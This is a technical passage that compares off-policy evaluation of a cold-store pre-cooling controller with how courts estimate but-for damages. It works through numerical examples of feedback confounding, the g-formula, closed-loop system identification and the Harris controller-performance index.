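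**Refitting with other model classes.** Two reasonable types of model can give very different answers from the same log. On one simulated task, Zhang and colleagues found that simulators that predicted measurements separately had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the true values, while those that predicted them in sequence had one of 0.90. The opponent should therefore refit the expert's model as, say, a linear regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network. If the controller does better under some of these and the old rule does better under others, the finding depends on the choice of model. Similar results are reassuring only where the log has data. If a compressor reaches full capacity at 35°C and the controller never pre-cooled above 32°C, all three models could give the same answer for a day at 38°C and be wrong.

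## How courts reconstruct the but-for world

Courts have long estimated what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently. They can seldom do this by reweighting the defendant's own records, because a price-fixing cartel, for example, doesn't charge competitive prices on randomly chosen days. Instead, they estimate the alternative from another period, another market or a model. A cold-store operator may also be able to use an earlier period, since the old rule ran before the controller did.

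### The procedure

In the damages guide of the US courts' reference manual, now in its fourth edition, Allen and colleagues set out a procedure that comes to four steps:

1. State what the defendant did and which part of it was wrongful.
2. Replace the wrongful conduct with proper conduct.
3. Work out the plaintiff's position in that but-for world, changing nothing else except the reasonably foreseeable economic consequences of the wrongful act.
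4. Subtract the plaintiff's actual position.

The exception in the third step is new. The previous edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) described a but-for world that differed from the actual one only in the harmful act. Suppose a controller lets a customer's fruit spoil and the customer then loses a supermarket contract. The lost contract belongs in the calculation only if the loss was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability is a legal question, so the expert may have to take the answer from the lawyers.

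Later events stay in the but-for world if they would have happened anyway. In one of the guide's examples, faulty paint starts to peel after a month, and the painter argues that a hurricane two months later would have ruined a proper paint job too. A controller's supplier could make the same argument if a power cut in August would have spoiled goods that the controller damaged in July.

The type of claim can also determine the alternative. For a broken promise, courts usually award expectation damages, which put the plaintiff where it would have been if the defendant had performed. For a false statement, they may award reliance damages, which put the plaintiff where it would have been if it had not relied on the statement. Suppose the supplier had promised the cold-store operator an average cost of $70 per site-day. Expectation damages would then be $9.90 per site-day. Reliance damages would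 be $7.90 per site-day, the estimated gap between the controller and the old rule, plus whatever the operator paid for the controller and can't get back. Only reliance damages require an estimate of how another policy would have done, because the contract sets the benchmark for expectation damages.

### Looking in another period

Suppose the old rule ran for 1,000 site-days the previous summer, of which 200 were hot, and that it cost $100 per hot site-day and $60 per mild one. Its average was $68.00, which is $11.90 less than the controller's $79.90 this summer. But this summer, 300 of the 1,000 site-days were hot. The old rule would have averaged $72.00 in that weather, so $4.00 of the gap was due to the weather and $7.90 remains.

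This is a before-and-after comparison. In a price-fixing case, an expert typically fits a regression to prices from before the cartel, uses it to predict prices during the cartel, and multiplies the difference between actual and predicted prices by the quantity sold. This is the same calculation as outcome regression in off-policy evaluation (OPE), except that the data come from the alternative policy itself. The analyst could also weight the data, counting each of last summer's hot days as 1.5 days and each mild day as 0.875. These weights correct for how often each kind of day occurred, not for which actions the controller chose, so the analyst doesn't need the action probabilities.

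Observing the alternative directly helps most when each decision affects later ones. A month under the old rule includes the effect of cold carried over from one day to the next, so the analyst doesn't need a month in which the controller happened to act like the old rule throughout. Such a month would occur about once in 18 million.

The analyst has to assume that nothing that affects costs changed between the two summers except the factors in the model. Opponents usually attack the comparison by naming something that did change. Allen and colleagues give the example of a merger just before a cartel began. If the merger raised prices and the regression omits it, the expert wrongly attributes the merger's effect to the cartel. In the cold store example, suppose electricity cost 5 percent more this summer and costs rise in proportion. The old rule would have cost $75.60 at this summer's prices,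 and the gap would be only $4.30.

Adding more factors to the model can also cause errors. A cartel that buys much of the supply of a raw material affects the material's price, so a regression that uses the actual price will give a biased but-for price. An analyst who adjusted cold-store costs for the afternoon room temperature would make a similar mistake, because pre-cooling lowers that temperature.

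The comparison isn't necessarily more precise than one based on the log alone. If daily costs vary by $40 within each type of weather, as before, the estimated gap has a standard error of about $1.90, compared with about $1.50 for the best estimates from the log. Last summer had more pre-cooled hot days, 200 instead of 60, but the chance variation in each summer is separate and doesn't cancel.

The comparison with last summer is useful mainly because it can fail for different reasons than the estimate from this summer's log. Suppose someone had chosen to pre-cool this summer mainly on hot days when the warehouse was nearly empty, and the log didn't record the load. The pre-cooled hot days in the log would look unusually cheap. Last summer the old rule pre-cooled on every hot day, regardless of load, so those days should have cost more than $100. They cost exactly $100, which is evidence against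 that confounder, unless some other change between the summers hid it. If electricity was cheaper last summer, for example, those days would have cost more than $100 at this summer's prices. The two methods would then disagree, and someone would have to explain why.

### Yardsticks, short windows and simulated markets

A yardstick is a similar business or asset that the wrongful act didn't affect. For the cold store, it could be a nearby warehouse that kept the old rule. Opponents dispute the similarity, or argue that the way the yardstick became available makes it unrepresentative. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a tire maker's negligence destroys a Boeing 737. The tire maker's expert values the plane at $23 million, based on sales of used 737s. The airline's expert values it at $42 million, arguing that airlines mostly sell their defective planes and keep the rest. Similarly,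 warehouses without a controller may be unrepresentative if the operator first installed controllers where costs were highest.

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose a group of warehouses kept the old rule through both summers, and their average cost rose by $3.00 after adjusting for weather. The same figure rose by $7.90 at the controller's warehouses, so the controller's estimated effect is an increase of $4.90. Anything that raised costs equally in both groups cancels, even if nobody recorded it. The estimate is valid only if both groups' costs would have followed parallel trends without the controller. This assumption fails if, say, the comparison warehouses had fixed-price electricity contracts and the others did not.

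An event study is a test for a sudden change. In securities cases, an expert predicts a company's share price movement from the market and its industry, then tests whether the unexplained part is large compared with the share's usual volatility. The test can't separate the effects of two pieces of company news released together. If a mining company admits on the same day that it overstated its reserves and that its largest mine has collapsed, an event study measures only their combined effect.

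The length of the window also matters. Suppose ten warehouses switched from the old rule to the controller on the same day and average costs rose by $7.90. After one week there would be 70 site-days and a standard error of about $4.80, so the rise would not be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level. After four weeks the standard error would fall to about $2.40 and the rise would be clear, but a new tariff or a heatwave would have had more time to affect costs. These standard errors assume that the site-days are independent and the predicted costs are exact.

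When no suitable period or comparator exists, experts sometimes simulate the market, using sales data or surveys to model what buyers would pay and what sellers would offer. Critics usually object that the simulated people behave unrealistically. For example, Allen and colleagues point out that a better model could predict that a brand-name drug gets more expensive when generic versions arrive, because the customers who stay with the brand are the ones willing to pay more for it. A simple model might predict that the drug gets cheaper.

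| Court method | Main assumption | Closest OPE counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before-and-after | Nothing else changed, apart from factors in the model | Outcome regression, or weights on situations, with data from the alternative itself |
| Yardstick | The comparator is alike in everything that affects the outcome | Records from a similar system that ran the alternative |
| Difference-in-differences | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | None in common use |
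| Event study | The model captures normal variation and nothing else happened in the window | Testing an outcome model's prediction errors after a change of policy |
| Simulated prices | The simulated buyers and sellers behave realistically | A learned simulator |

Like subtracting a baseline from every outcome, difference-in-differences removes something the two sides share. It can remove bias from an unrecorded factor, whereas a baseline only reduces chance error. This makes it a useful addition to OPE wherever some sites kept the old rule.

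### Several faults at once

Plaintiffs often complain about several acts, and a court may find only some of them wrongful. An estimate of the acts' combined effect may then be useless, as *Comcast* showed. Estimating each act's effect separately doesn't solve the problem, because the separate effects may not add up to the combined one.

Suppose the complaint is that the controller used an out-of-date tariff and had a misplaced temperature sensor. The controller failed to pre-cool on 240 hot site-days, at an extra cost of $30 each, or $7,200 in total. If either fault alone would have prevented pre-cooling on those days, correcting just one saves nothing, because the other still prevents it. Each fault's separate damages are then zero, though the two together cost $7,200. If instead the controller failed to pre-cool only because both faults were present, correcting either one would save the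 whole $7,200, so the separate damages add up to $14,400, twice the actual loss.

Allen and colleagues therefore call for a separate but-for world for each combination of acts, with any act the court finds lawful left in place. In the first version of the example, an operator who proved only the tariff complaint would recover nothing. This follows from the procedure, though it may seem harsh to an operator who had two things go wrong.

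Ten challenged acts can form 1,023 combinations, and Allen and colleagues say that covering them would take more than 1,000 separate studies. The work is easier for a controller, because an engineer who still has the software can rerun it with each combination of faults corrected, and the analyst can estimate the cost of each resulting policy if there is enough overlap. A court can also reduce the work by deciding which acts were wrongful before it hears evidence about damages.

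### Losses the plaintiff could have avoided

Plaintiffs can't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided, a limit known as the duty to mitigate. Suppose that after 600 site-days the cold-store operator had good evidence that the controller was wasting money, and could have restored the old rule by changing a setting. The supplier would argue that the last 400 site-days don't count. At $7.90 per site-day, that would reduce the claim from $7,900 to $4,740. The reduction would be larger if most of the hot days came late in the summer, so the analyst should estimate the two periods separately instead of using the overall average.

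A defendant can also use the cost of avoiding a loss as evidence of how large the loss was. In the guide's example, a fire makes an insurance company's offices unusable, and the company claims $10 million, including losses from customers who left permanently. It could have moved to temporary offices for $350,000. The defendant argues that the company didn't move because it knew it would lose less than $350,000 by staying. The company can reply that moving wouldn't have kept the customers. For a controller, the equivalent evidence might be an operator's decision not to pay for a software update that would have fixed the fault.

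In OPE terms, mitigation changes what the but-for policy is compared with. The but-for policy still runs for the whole period. Until the date when the plaintiff should have acted, the analyst compares it with what happened. After that date, the analyst compares it with what would have happened if the plaintiff had acted sensibly, which may involve a second policy that never ran.

### Proving a loss and proving its size

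US courts require firmer proof that the defendant caused some loss than of how large the loss was. A leading source of this rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three companies dominated the trade in parchment paper and charged uniform prices. After Story Parchment entered the market, they conspired to undercut it and eventually sold below the cost of production. A jury awarded $65,000, which the trial judge tripled under antitrust law. The appeals court threw out the award because it thought that the companies might have cut prices just as far without conspiring, and that the loss was speculative.

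The Supreme Court disagreed. It found that the fact of damage was certain and only the amount was uncertain, and said that a reasonable estimate of the amount was enough. The jury had seen Story Parchment's prices before and after the price cuts. The trial judge had told the jurors to use the difference only if the old prices were reasonable and would have lasted without the conspiracy. Any before-and-after comparison assumes that the earlier conditions would have lasted.

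The owners of a Chicago cinema relied on the same rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). Film distributors and rival cinemas had conspired to let the rivals show films first. The owners had two estimates of their loss over five years:

- **Yardstick:** a rival cinema of similar size, which got films a week earlier, took in $115,982 more after film rental.
- **Before-and-after:** the owners' own receipts were $125,659 lower than their receipts from the four preceding years implied. Before double features became common, they had still been able to get some films that nobody else had shown.

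The jury awarded $120,000 before tripling. The appeals court rejected both comparisons because nobody could know what either cinema would have earned in a free market. The Supreme Court restored the award, reasoning that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty its wrong created. Otherwise, the more thoroughly a defendant destroyed the normal market, the less it would have to pay.

Justice Frankfurter accepted the rule but dissented because he thought the owners hadn't proved any loss. Without a conspiracy, each distributor might still have chosen, perhaps lawfully, to supply its own affiliated cinemas first. The close agreement between the two estimates doesn't rebut his objection, since both assume that the cinema would have got films earlier in a free market.

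The rule is hard to apply to a statistical estimate, because the same number is used to show both that there was a loss and how large it was. With plain importance weights, the 95 percent interval for the controller's extra cost ran from $0.06 to $15.74 per site-day, which suggests there was some loss but leaves its size very uncertain. When warehouses' costs were correlated, the interval ran from −$2.90 to $18.70, so there may have been no loss. A court doesn't have to use a 95 percent standard, but leniency about the amount can't by itself make up for weak evidence that there was any loss.

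Other evidence can show that harm was likely without establishing its amount. In *Story Parchment*, the conspirators' below-cost sales made some harm likely whatever the exact figures were. An engineer might likewise show that an out-of-date tariff could only have made the controller run its compressors at more expensive times. The log would then be needed only to estimate the amount of harm, and a wide interval would weaken the claim less.

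Lawyers and economists also treat chance outcomes differently. Allen and colleagues imagine a company that loses the opportunity to sell a drug with a 90 percent chance of approval. Approval would bring a profit of $2 billion, and rejection a loss of $1 billion. A court may treat approval as certain and award $2 billion, but an economist would calculate a probability-weighted average of $1.7 billion. If the chance of approval were 40 percent, a court might award nothing, while the economist's figure would be $200 million. The value of a policy is the same kind of average, so an expert who reports that value should make sure the court wants an average.

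### Mismanaged portfolios and a trading system

A broker with authority to trade a client's account resembles a controller because both make many decisions, and nobody can say exactly what a better one would have done. Lila Miley sued the brokerage Oppenheimer for "churning" her account, or trading excessively to earn commissions. She won more than $54,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages, and Oppenheimer appealed.

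Judge Goldberg (1981), in *Miley v. Oppenheimer & Company, Inc*, observed that there are countless legitimate ways to manage an account, each with a different result, so no one could calculate the exact trading loss. The court approved estimating it by comparison with a stock index, the Dow Jones Industrials or the Standard and Poor's, unless the portfolio was specialised or someone could show that another measure was more accurate. It rejected awarding the whole fall in the account's value, because that would treat every trade as wrongful and ignore the ordinary risks of the market. It also rejected awarding nothing for the fall, which would treat every trade as proper. Miley could also recover excessive commissions, which the court considered a separate harm.

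Goldberg also held that no single trade amounts to churning. A court has to compare the account's whole history with what the client wanted. Likewise, one day of poor results neither proves nor disproves a claim that a controller had a bad policy.

The index method came from Judge Oakes (1978) in *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon & Co*, a case about an eye doctor whose adviser had replaced good shares with speculative ones. Oakes took the fall in the portfolio's value and reduced it by the percentage fall in the market. Under this formula, an investor can receive damages even when the portfolio did as well as the market. If a $100,000 portfolio falls to $75,000 while the market also falls 25 percent, the formula reduces the $25,000 loss by 25 percent, leaving damages of $18,750.

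When the case returned two years later, the Second Circuit instead adjusted the starting value by the change in the index and then subtracted the final value (*Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon & Co*, 1980). In the example, the adjusted starting value is $75,000, so the damages are correctly zero. Goldberg's court still approved the older formula the following year. The two formulas sound nearly the same in words, which is a good reason to test any damages formula on a case where the answer is obvious.

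The simplest measure is the client's out-of-pocket loss, which uses no comparator. *McCann on Churning* rejects it because it ignores what the money could have earned elsewhere. Under this measure, an account that grew by 2 percent while the market grew by 20 percent would count as undamaged.

An index is a convenient benchmark because it covers the same period as the disputed trades, anyone can look it up, and one client's account barely affects it. But a broad stock market index may be the wrong alternative for a client who asked for safety. Controllers rarely have a comparable benchmark, because nobody publishes what an average cold store would have cost to run yesterday.

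A London dispute over an automated trading system called K1 was closer to a controller case. K1 was supposed to estimate investors' mood from news and social media and use it to trade US stock futures. The investment firm Tyndaris used K1 to trade for a client company, VWM, which stopped the trading after heavy losses in early 2018. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The case appears to have ended without a ruling on those allegations, so it offers no precedent for judging an algorithm's trades. The court might not have needed to judge the trades anyway. If VWM would never have used K1 without the alleged misstatements, its losses should be compared with the results of whatever it would have done with the money instead, rather than with the results of a better trading algorithm.

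### Energy-savings contracts

The building industry makes this kind of comparison routinely. Under an energy-savings contract, a contractor improves a building and the owner pays out of the savings. No meter can measure energy that the building didn't use, so the parties compare metered use with a modelled baseline. A widely used standard, the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), defines the saving in essence as

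saving = adjusted baseline − metered use

The adjusted baseline is the building's earlier energy use, restated for the later period's weather, occupancy and other conditions. The method is a before-and-after comparison with a regression. Applied to the cold store's costs instead of energy, it gives a saving of $72.00 − $79.90 = −$7.90.

Guideline 14, from the engineering society ASHRAE, adds error limits. A building simulation calibrated to monthly data may have an average bias of up to 5 percent and a typical monthly error of up to 15 percent. The limits for hourly data are 10 and 30 percent. A model can pass these tests and still be too inaccurate for a particular dispute. Five percent of $72.00 is $3.60, so a baseline within the monthly limit could be wrong by nearly half of the disputed $7.90.

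The guideline also limits the uncertainty, at 68 percent confidence, to half of the reported saving. This limit is more useful in a dispute because it depends on the size of the saving. A 68 percent confidence level corresponds to about one standard error, so a saving of $7.90 would need a standard error of $3.95 or less. The comparison with last summer easily meets the limit, with a standard error of about $1.90, and plain importance weighting narrowly misses it, at $4.00. An estimate that just meets the limit is two standard errors from zero, so the limit is close to an ordinary 95 percent test.

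The parties to these contracts can also agree on the baseline period, the model and the adjustments before either side knows the result. This avoids much of the later argument, although an owner or contractor may still try to manipulate the baseline. An operator buying a controller could write the same terms into the purchase contract and name the old rule as the baseline.

### What each tradition does better

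Courts are better at choosing the alternative, since they ask what the defendant should have done before anyone calculates what it would have cost. They also consider how other people would have reacted. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a firm unlawfully keeps rivals out of the market for printer ink, and one rival claims the profits it would have made at the prices actually charged. The defendant replies that other rivals would also have entered and driven prices down. Most off-policy evaluation methods assume that prices and other people's behavior would stay the same under the alternative policy. That is reasonable for one warehouse, but if a supplier's controllers shifted electricity use at thousands of warehouses to the night, they could raise the night price for everyone, and no single warehouse's log would show what the price would have been otherwise.

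Courts are also used to asking who made the data and why. Allen and colleagues rank common sources by how far an expert should presume them valid. A company's ordinary accounting and sales records come near the top, and its own study of damages prepared for the lawsuit comes last. A controller's log is closer to the ordinary records, while an estimate that one party's expert derives from the log is closer to the damages study.

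OPE is better at showing when the data are insufficient. An importance weight of 50, for example, shows that the estimate is counting one record as many. An expert using a yardstick has no equivalent number for how far the comparator differs from the plaintiff. OPE can also evaluate a policy that has never run anywhere, such as the same controller with a corrected tariff, for which there is no earlier period or similar warehouse to examine.

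An analyst can combine the two methods by fitting the cost model to last summer's records and using it in a doubly robust estimate with this summer's log. But this won't resolve a disagreement between them. If electricity was 5 percent more expensive this summer and the model allows for that, it predicts $75.60 for the old rule. The weighted correction then reduces this by $3.60 to $72.00, the estimate from the log alone, because the estimator assumes that the log has no hidden confounder. An expert should therefore also report the two estimates separately, so the court can see any disagreement.

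## When the controller's own actions shaped the data

Even a log that records everything relevant can be misleading, because the controller's earlier actions helped produce the situations in which it later acted. This is called feedback confounding. For example, if the controller pre-cools the store on Monday, the store is less likely to be warm on Tuesday, which affects both what the controller does on Tuesday and that day's cost.

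*Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives an example of this problem from HIV treatment. Until 2016, patients started antiretroviral drugs only after their count of CD4 immune cells had dropped below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, the new count influenced later treatment, and both the count and the treatment influenced the patient's health.

### A two-day example

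In a simplified cold store, a coin toss decides whether to pre-cool on day 1. The store is warm that night with probability 0.2 after pre-cooling and 0.6 without it. On day 2 the controller pre-cools with probability 0.9 if the night was warm and 0.3 if it was cool. Only the cost on day 2 counts. A log of 1,000 two-day records, in exactly the expected proportions, would look like this.

| Day 1 | Night | Day 2 | Records | Cost |
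| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-cooled | Cool | Pre-cooled | 120 | $60 |
| Pre-cooled | Cool | Not | 280 | $50 |
| Pre-cooled | Warm | Pre-cooled | 90 | $90 |
| Pre-cooled | Warm | Not | 10 | $120 |
| Not | Cool | Pre-cooled | 60 | $60 |
| Not | Cool | Not | 140 | $50 |
| Not | Warm | Pre-cooled | 270 | $90 |
| Not | Warm | Not | 30 | $120 |

The controller's mean cost is $69. Never pre-cooling would make 60 percent of nights warm and cost $92 on average. Always pre-cooling would make 20 percent warm and cost $66, so the true difference between these two policies is $26. The controller did better than never pre-cooling and slightly worse than always pre-cooling.

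Comparing only the records that match each policy distorts the share of warm nights, because the controller nearly always pre-cooled after one. In the 170 records with no pre-cooling on either day, warm nights make up 18 percent of the group instead of 60 percent, and the mean cost is about $62.40. In the 210 records with pre-cooling on both days, they make up 43 percent instead of 20 percent, and the mean cost is about $72.90. This comparison makes never pre-cooling look $10.50 cheaper.

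Adjusting for the night's temperature, as the analyst earlier adjusted for the weather, corrects the sign but still misses most of the difference. After a warm night, never pre-cooling costs $30 more than always pre-cooling, and after a cool night it costs $10 less. Since 40 percent of all nights were warm, the average difference is 0.4 × $30 − 0.6 × $10 = $6.

| Method | Never pre-cool | Always pre-cool | How the controller's $69 appears |
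| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching records | $62.40 | $72.90 | Worse than never, better than always |
| Ordinary adjustment | $78 | $72 | Better than both |
| Truth | $92 | $66 | Better than never, worse than always |

Ordinary adjustment for temperature fails because it gives both policies the same 40 percent of warm nights. The comparison then leaves out the main benefit of pre-cooling on day 1, which is preventing warm nights. But the analyst can't ignore temperature either, because it influenced the controller's choice on day 2.

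*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes a further danger called collider bias. Suppose half the stores receive a heavy load of produce on day 1, nobody logs it, and it adds $20 to the next day's cost. With a heavy load, the probability of a warm night is 0.4 after pre-cooling and 1 without it. With a light load, the probabilities are 0 and 0.2. A store that stayed cool without pre-cooling must have had a light load, while 37.5 percent of those that stayed cool after pre-cooling had a heavy one. Among cool nights, pre-cooling on day 1 therefore appears to add $7.50 to the next day's cost, even though the coin toss was independent of the loads.

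### The g-formula

James Robins, co-author of the causal inference textbook mentioned earlier, developed a formula that avoids both errors. For two decisions with one measurement between them, it is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ P(l | a₁) · E[Y | a₁, l, a₂]

The left side is the mean cost if everyone took action a₁ on day 1 and a₂ on day 2. On the right, l is the night's temperature. The formula weights each temperature by how often it follows a₁, whereas ordinary adjustment uses how often it occurred in the whole log. With numbers from the table:

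- **Never:** 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $120 = $92
- **Always:** 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $90 = $66

The formula also works for rules that respond to the temperature. Pre-cooling on day 1, and on day 2 only after a warm night, would cost 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $90 = $58, less than any policy considered so far.

The main condition is sequential exchangeability, which means that at each decision there is no hidden confounder, given the history recorded so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists it beside consistency as a requirement for interpreting such comparisons causally. The unlogged heavy loads don't violate it, because they influenced the controller only through the temperature, which the log records. They would add $10 to each policy's estimated cost and leave the $26 difference unchanged. The formula would fail if the controller had seen the loads directly.

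With dozens of sensor readings over many days, few records share the same history, so an analyst can't read averages from a table. The software package *gfoRmula* fits statistical models of how each measurement and the outcome depend on the past. The analyst can then use these models to simulate the alternative policy one step at a time, though errors can compound as they do in the learned simulators described earlier.

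### The same answer from sequential weights

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* gives an equivalent formula that divides each matching record by the probability of its actions. This is the sequential importance weighting from the earlier section, applied to two decisions.

| Policy | Night | Matching records | Probability of both actions | Weight | Records represented |
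| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Cool | 140 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 2.86 | 400 |
| Never | Warm | 30 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 20 | 600 |
| Always | Cool | 120 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 6.67 | 800 |
| Always | Warm | 90 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 2.22 | 200 |

The weighted means are again $92 and $66. The weights give each policy its correct share of warm nights, 60 percent and 20 percent, without a model of how pre-cooling affects temperature.

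However, the estimate for never pre-cooling depends heavily on 30 records, from the rare occasions when the controller did not pre-cool after a warm night. They account for $72 of the $92. When a controller reliably avoids expensive mistakes, its logs contain few records of what those mistakes cost. The effective sample size for never pre-cooling is only 76, from 1,000 records. If costs vary by $40 within each row of the first table, the $26 difference has a standard error of about $5.70.

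Agreement between the two methods means little here because both use the same group averages. Comparing them is a useful check in a larger problem, where the g-formula depends on models of temperature and cost and the weights depend on a model of the controller. A large disagreement then suggests that at least one of the models is wrong.

### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers met a version of this problem decades ago in system identification, the task of estimating how a plant responds to its inputs. A plant runs in closed loop when a controller sets the inputs in response to the outputs, as a thermostat does. The most common reason for using closed-loop data is that engineers don't want to switch off the controller in a working plant.

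Let yₜ be a room's temperature above its target, uₜ the extra cooling and eₜ a random disturbance such as an open door. The room behaves as follows:

yₜ = 0.9 yₜ₋₁ − 0.5 uₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If the controller always sets uₜ = 0.8 yₜ, substituting this into the equation gives yₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + eₜ. We can estimate the 0.5 from the log, but we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the cooling. Three very different rooms would produce the same log. In the table, the disturbances have a variance of 1, and the alternative is a gentler controller with uₜ = 0.4 yₜ.

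| Room | Share of excess heat left after one step without cooling | Effect of one unit of cooling | Temperature variance, actual controller | Temperature variance, gentler controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Cooling does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Cooling is twice as strong | 1.3 | −1.0 | 1.33 | 5.26 |

Different experts could each pick a different one of these rooms, show that it fits the log perfectly, and reach different conclusions about the alternative. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows that with such a fixed controller, infinitely many pairs of values fit equally well. The log has no overlap, because the controller never responded to the same temperature with two different amounts of cooling. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) points out that even knowing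 the controller's exact setting doesn't help.

They also show that some standard methods would recover the inverse of the controller instead of the plant's response. In this example, the analyst would conclude that each unit of cooling raises the temperature by 1/0.8 = 1.25 degrees, because the cooling runs hardest when the room is warmest.

More data doesn't remove such errors. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students analyse 10,000 measurements from a closed loop. Spectral analysis, a standard method, produces a false peak in the plant's response, with a narrow confidence interval. Feedback had carried past disturbances into the input, so the method attributed some of their effects to the input.

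### What outside excitation adds

The simplest cure is variation that does not come from the feedback. If the cold store's controller had used the gentler setting for part of the period, the log would show that 0.7 of each step's excess heat remained under that setting, compared with 0.5 under the other. Two equations then determine both unknowns:

- p − 0.8q = 0.5
- p − 0.4q = 0.7

The only solution is p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, which are the room's true values. Pelckmans shows that any two different settings are enough in this kind of example. An analyst should therefore look for old tuning changes in the log, though they help only if the room stayed the same.

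An engineer can also add a small random signal to the controller's commands. Say a coin toss raises or lowers the cooling by one unit at each step. The tosses are unrelated to open doors, so any link between a toss and the next temperature must come from the cooling. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses such a signal as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the input that is independent of the disturbances. In the example, an analyst with 1,000 steps of data could estimate the cooling effect of −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04. If the signal were a tenth as large, the analyst would need roughly 100 times as many steps for the same precision.

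Planned changes to the target temperature can serve the same purpose, but only if the reasons for them were unrelated to the disturbances. If a manager lowers the target because warm produce is on its way, that change is also part of the feedback.

Some methods can give wrong results even when the data contain outside variation. Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10* that the prediction-error method, which chooses the model that best predicts the next output, works on closed-loop data if the data vary enough and the model can describe both the plant and the way disturbances persist. In the Linköping exercise, a model with the right structure for the plant but no model of the disturbances was very inaccurate. Adding a suitable disturbance model made it nearly correct.

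An indirect approach first estimates how the whole loop responds to changes in the target, then uses the known controller to work out the plant's own response. It can work with a crude disturbance model, but it requires a record of the target and the exact control rule. If a compressor reached its limit and could not follow a command, the written rule is wrong for those moments. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) shows that most of these approaches are prediction-error methods that write the plant and disturbance models in different ways. The choice among them affects bias and precision, but it can't make up for variation missing from the log.

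Some closed loops supply enough information by themselves. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that an added signal is unnecessary if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the plant. But Gustavsson and colleagues warn that an analyst generally can't confirm these conditions from the same log, because they depend on the plant's true complexity. An expert who relies on the result needs engineering evidence about the plant.

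### The Harris index

The Harris index compares the actual variation under a controller with the part that no controller could have prevented, and it does not require a model of the plant. If cooling takes several minutes to have any effect, for example, the unavoidable part is the temperature variation that disturbances cause in those minutes.

To calculate it, an engineer fits a time-series model to the output alone and works out how long a single disturbance remains visible. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be the effect of one disturbance on the current reading and later ones, with h₀ = 1, and let d be the delay in readings. If σₑ² is the variance of the disturbances, the lowest achievable output variance is

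σ²min = σₑ² (h₀² + h₁² + … + h²d₋₁)

The controller can't affect these first d terms. Thornhill, Huang and Shah (2003), in *Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control*, write the index as

η = σ²min / σ²y = (h₀² + … + h²d₋₁) / (h₀² + h₁² + h₂² + …)

where σ²y is the actual variance. A score of 1 means that no controller could have kept the output steadier. Some engineers use the inverse ratio, in which higher numbers are worse.

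In the room above, half of each disturbance remains at the next reading, so the effects are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their squares add up to 1.33. Cooling affects the next reading, so d = 1 and the index is 1/1.33 = 0.75. All three rooms in the table get this score. For the true room, a controller with uₜ = 1.8 yₜ would achieve the minimum. If cooling were twice as strong, the right setting would be 1.3, and if cooling did nothing, no setting could reach the minimum. So the index is based on the assumption that the input works, and an engineer cannot learn from it how to improve the controller.

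The index became popular because it suits large plants. *Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002) reports that a typical process plant has 2,000 to 4,000 control loops and that the average engineer looks after 400. Checking a loop by hand takes about two hours, so all 400 would take about 20 working weeks. Engineers can use an automatic score to decide which loops to check first.

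A low score is much weaker evidence that anyone was at fault. Dumont and colleagues call the comparison generally too pessimistic, because it ignores limits on the equipment and the structure of the existing controller. It can also set an impossible target for plants that first respond in the wrong direction. Minimum-variance control may require action vigorous enough to wear out valves and motors, so a careful engineer might accept a lower score. Ye's *Performance assessment of feedback controller output and process output* therefore proposes an index that balances steady output against excessive control action.

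A less demanding benchmark can change how a controller is rated. Dumont and colleagues describe one that lets the effect of a disturbance fade after the delay, halving at each further reading. The example controller does this, so it reaches 75 percent of the ideal under the Harris index and 100 percent under the less demanding benchmark.

The score also depends on what happened during logging. In pilot-plant tests, Thornhill and colleagues found that a controller's score after a change of target was unrelated to its score during steady running. Persistent oscillation makes the score invalid. Storage software can also distort the data. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, compressing the records raised a loop's measured variance from 32.15 to 53.85, although plots of the two versions looked much the same.

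The index is the wrong measure for pre-cooling. A controller that chills the store when power is cheap and then lets it warm up varies the temperature by design, so it could score badly on the index and still have the lowest power bill.

### When the alternative would have changed the market

The g-formula can use one store's log to account for feedback through that store's own temperature, but not for the problem noted earlier, in which many controllers together raise the price of power. Statisticians call that problem interference, where one unit's action affects another unit's outcome.

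In the running case, the controller pre-cooled on 20 percent of hot site-days, and those days cost $100 on average. Suppose every warehouse in the region uses the same controller, and each extra 10 percentage points of warehouses pre-cooling on a hot night raises power prices enough to add $3 to the cost of a pre-cooled day. If one warehouse switched to the old rule, the estimate of its costs would hold, but if all of them switched, the share pre-cooling on hot nights would rise by 80 points and a pre-cooled hot day would cost $124. The old rule would then cost $79.20 per site-day instead of $72.00, and its advantage over the controller would shrink from $7.90 to $0.70.

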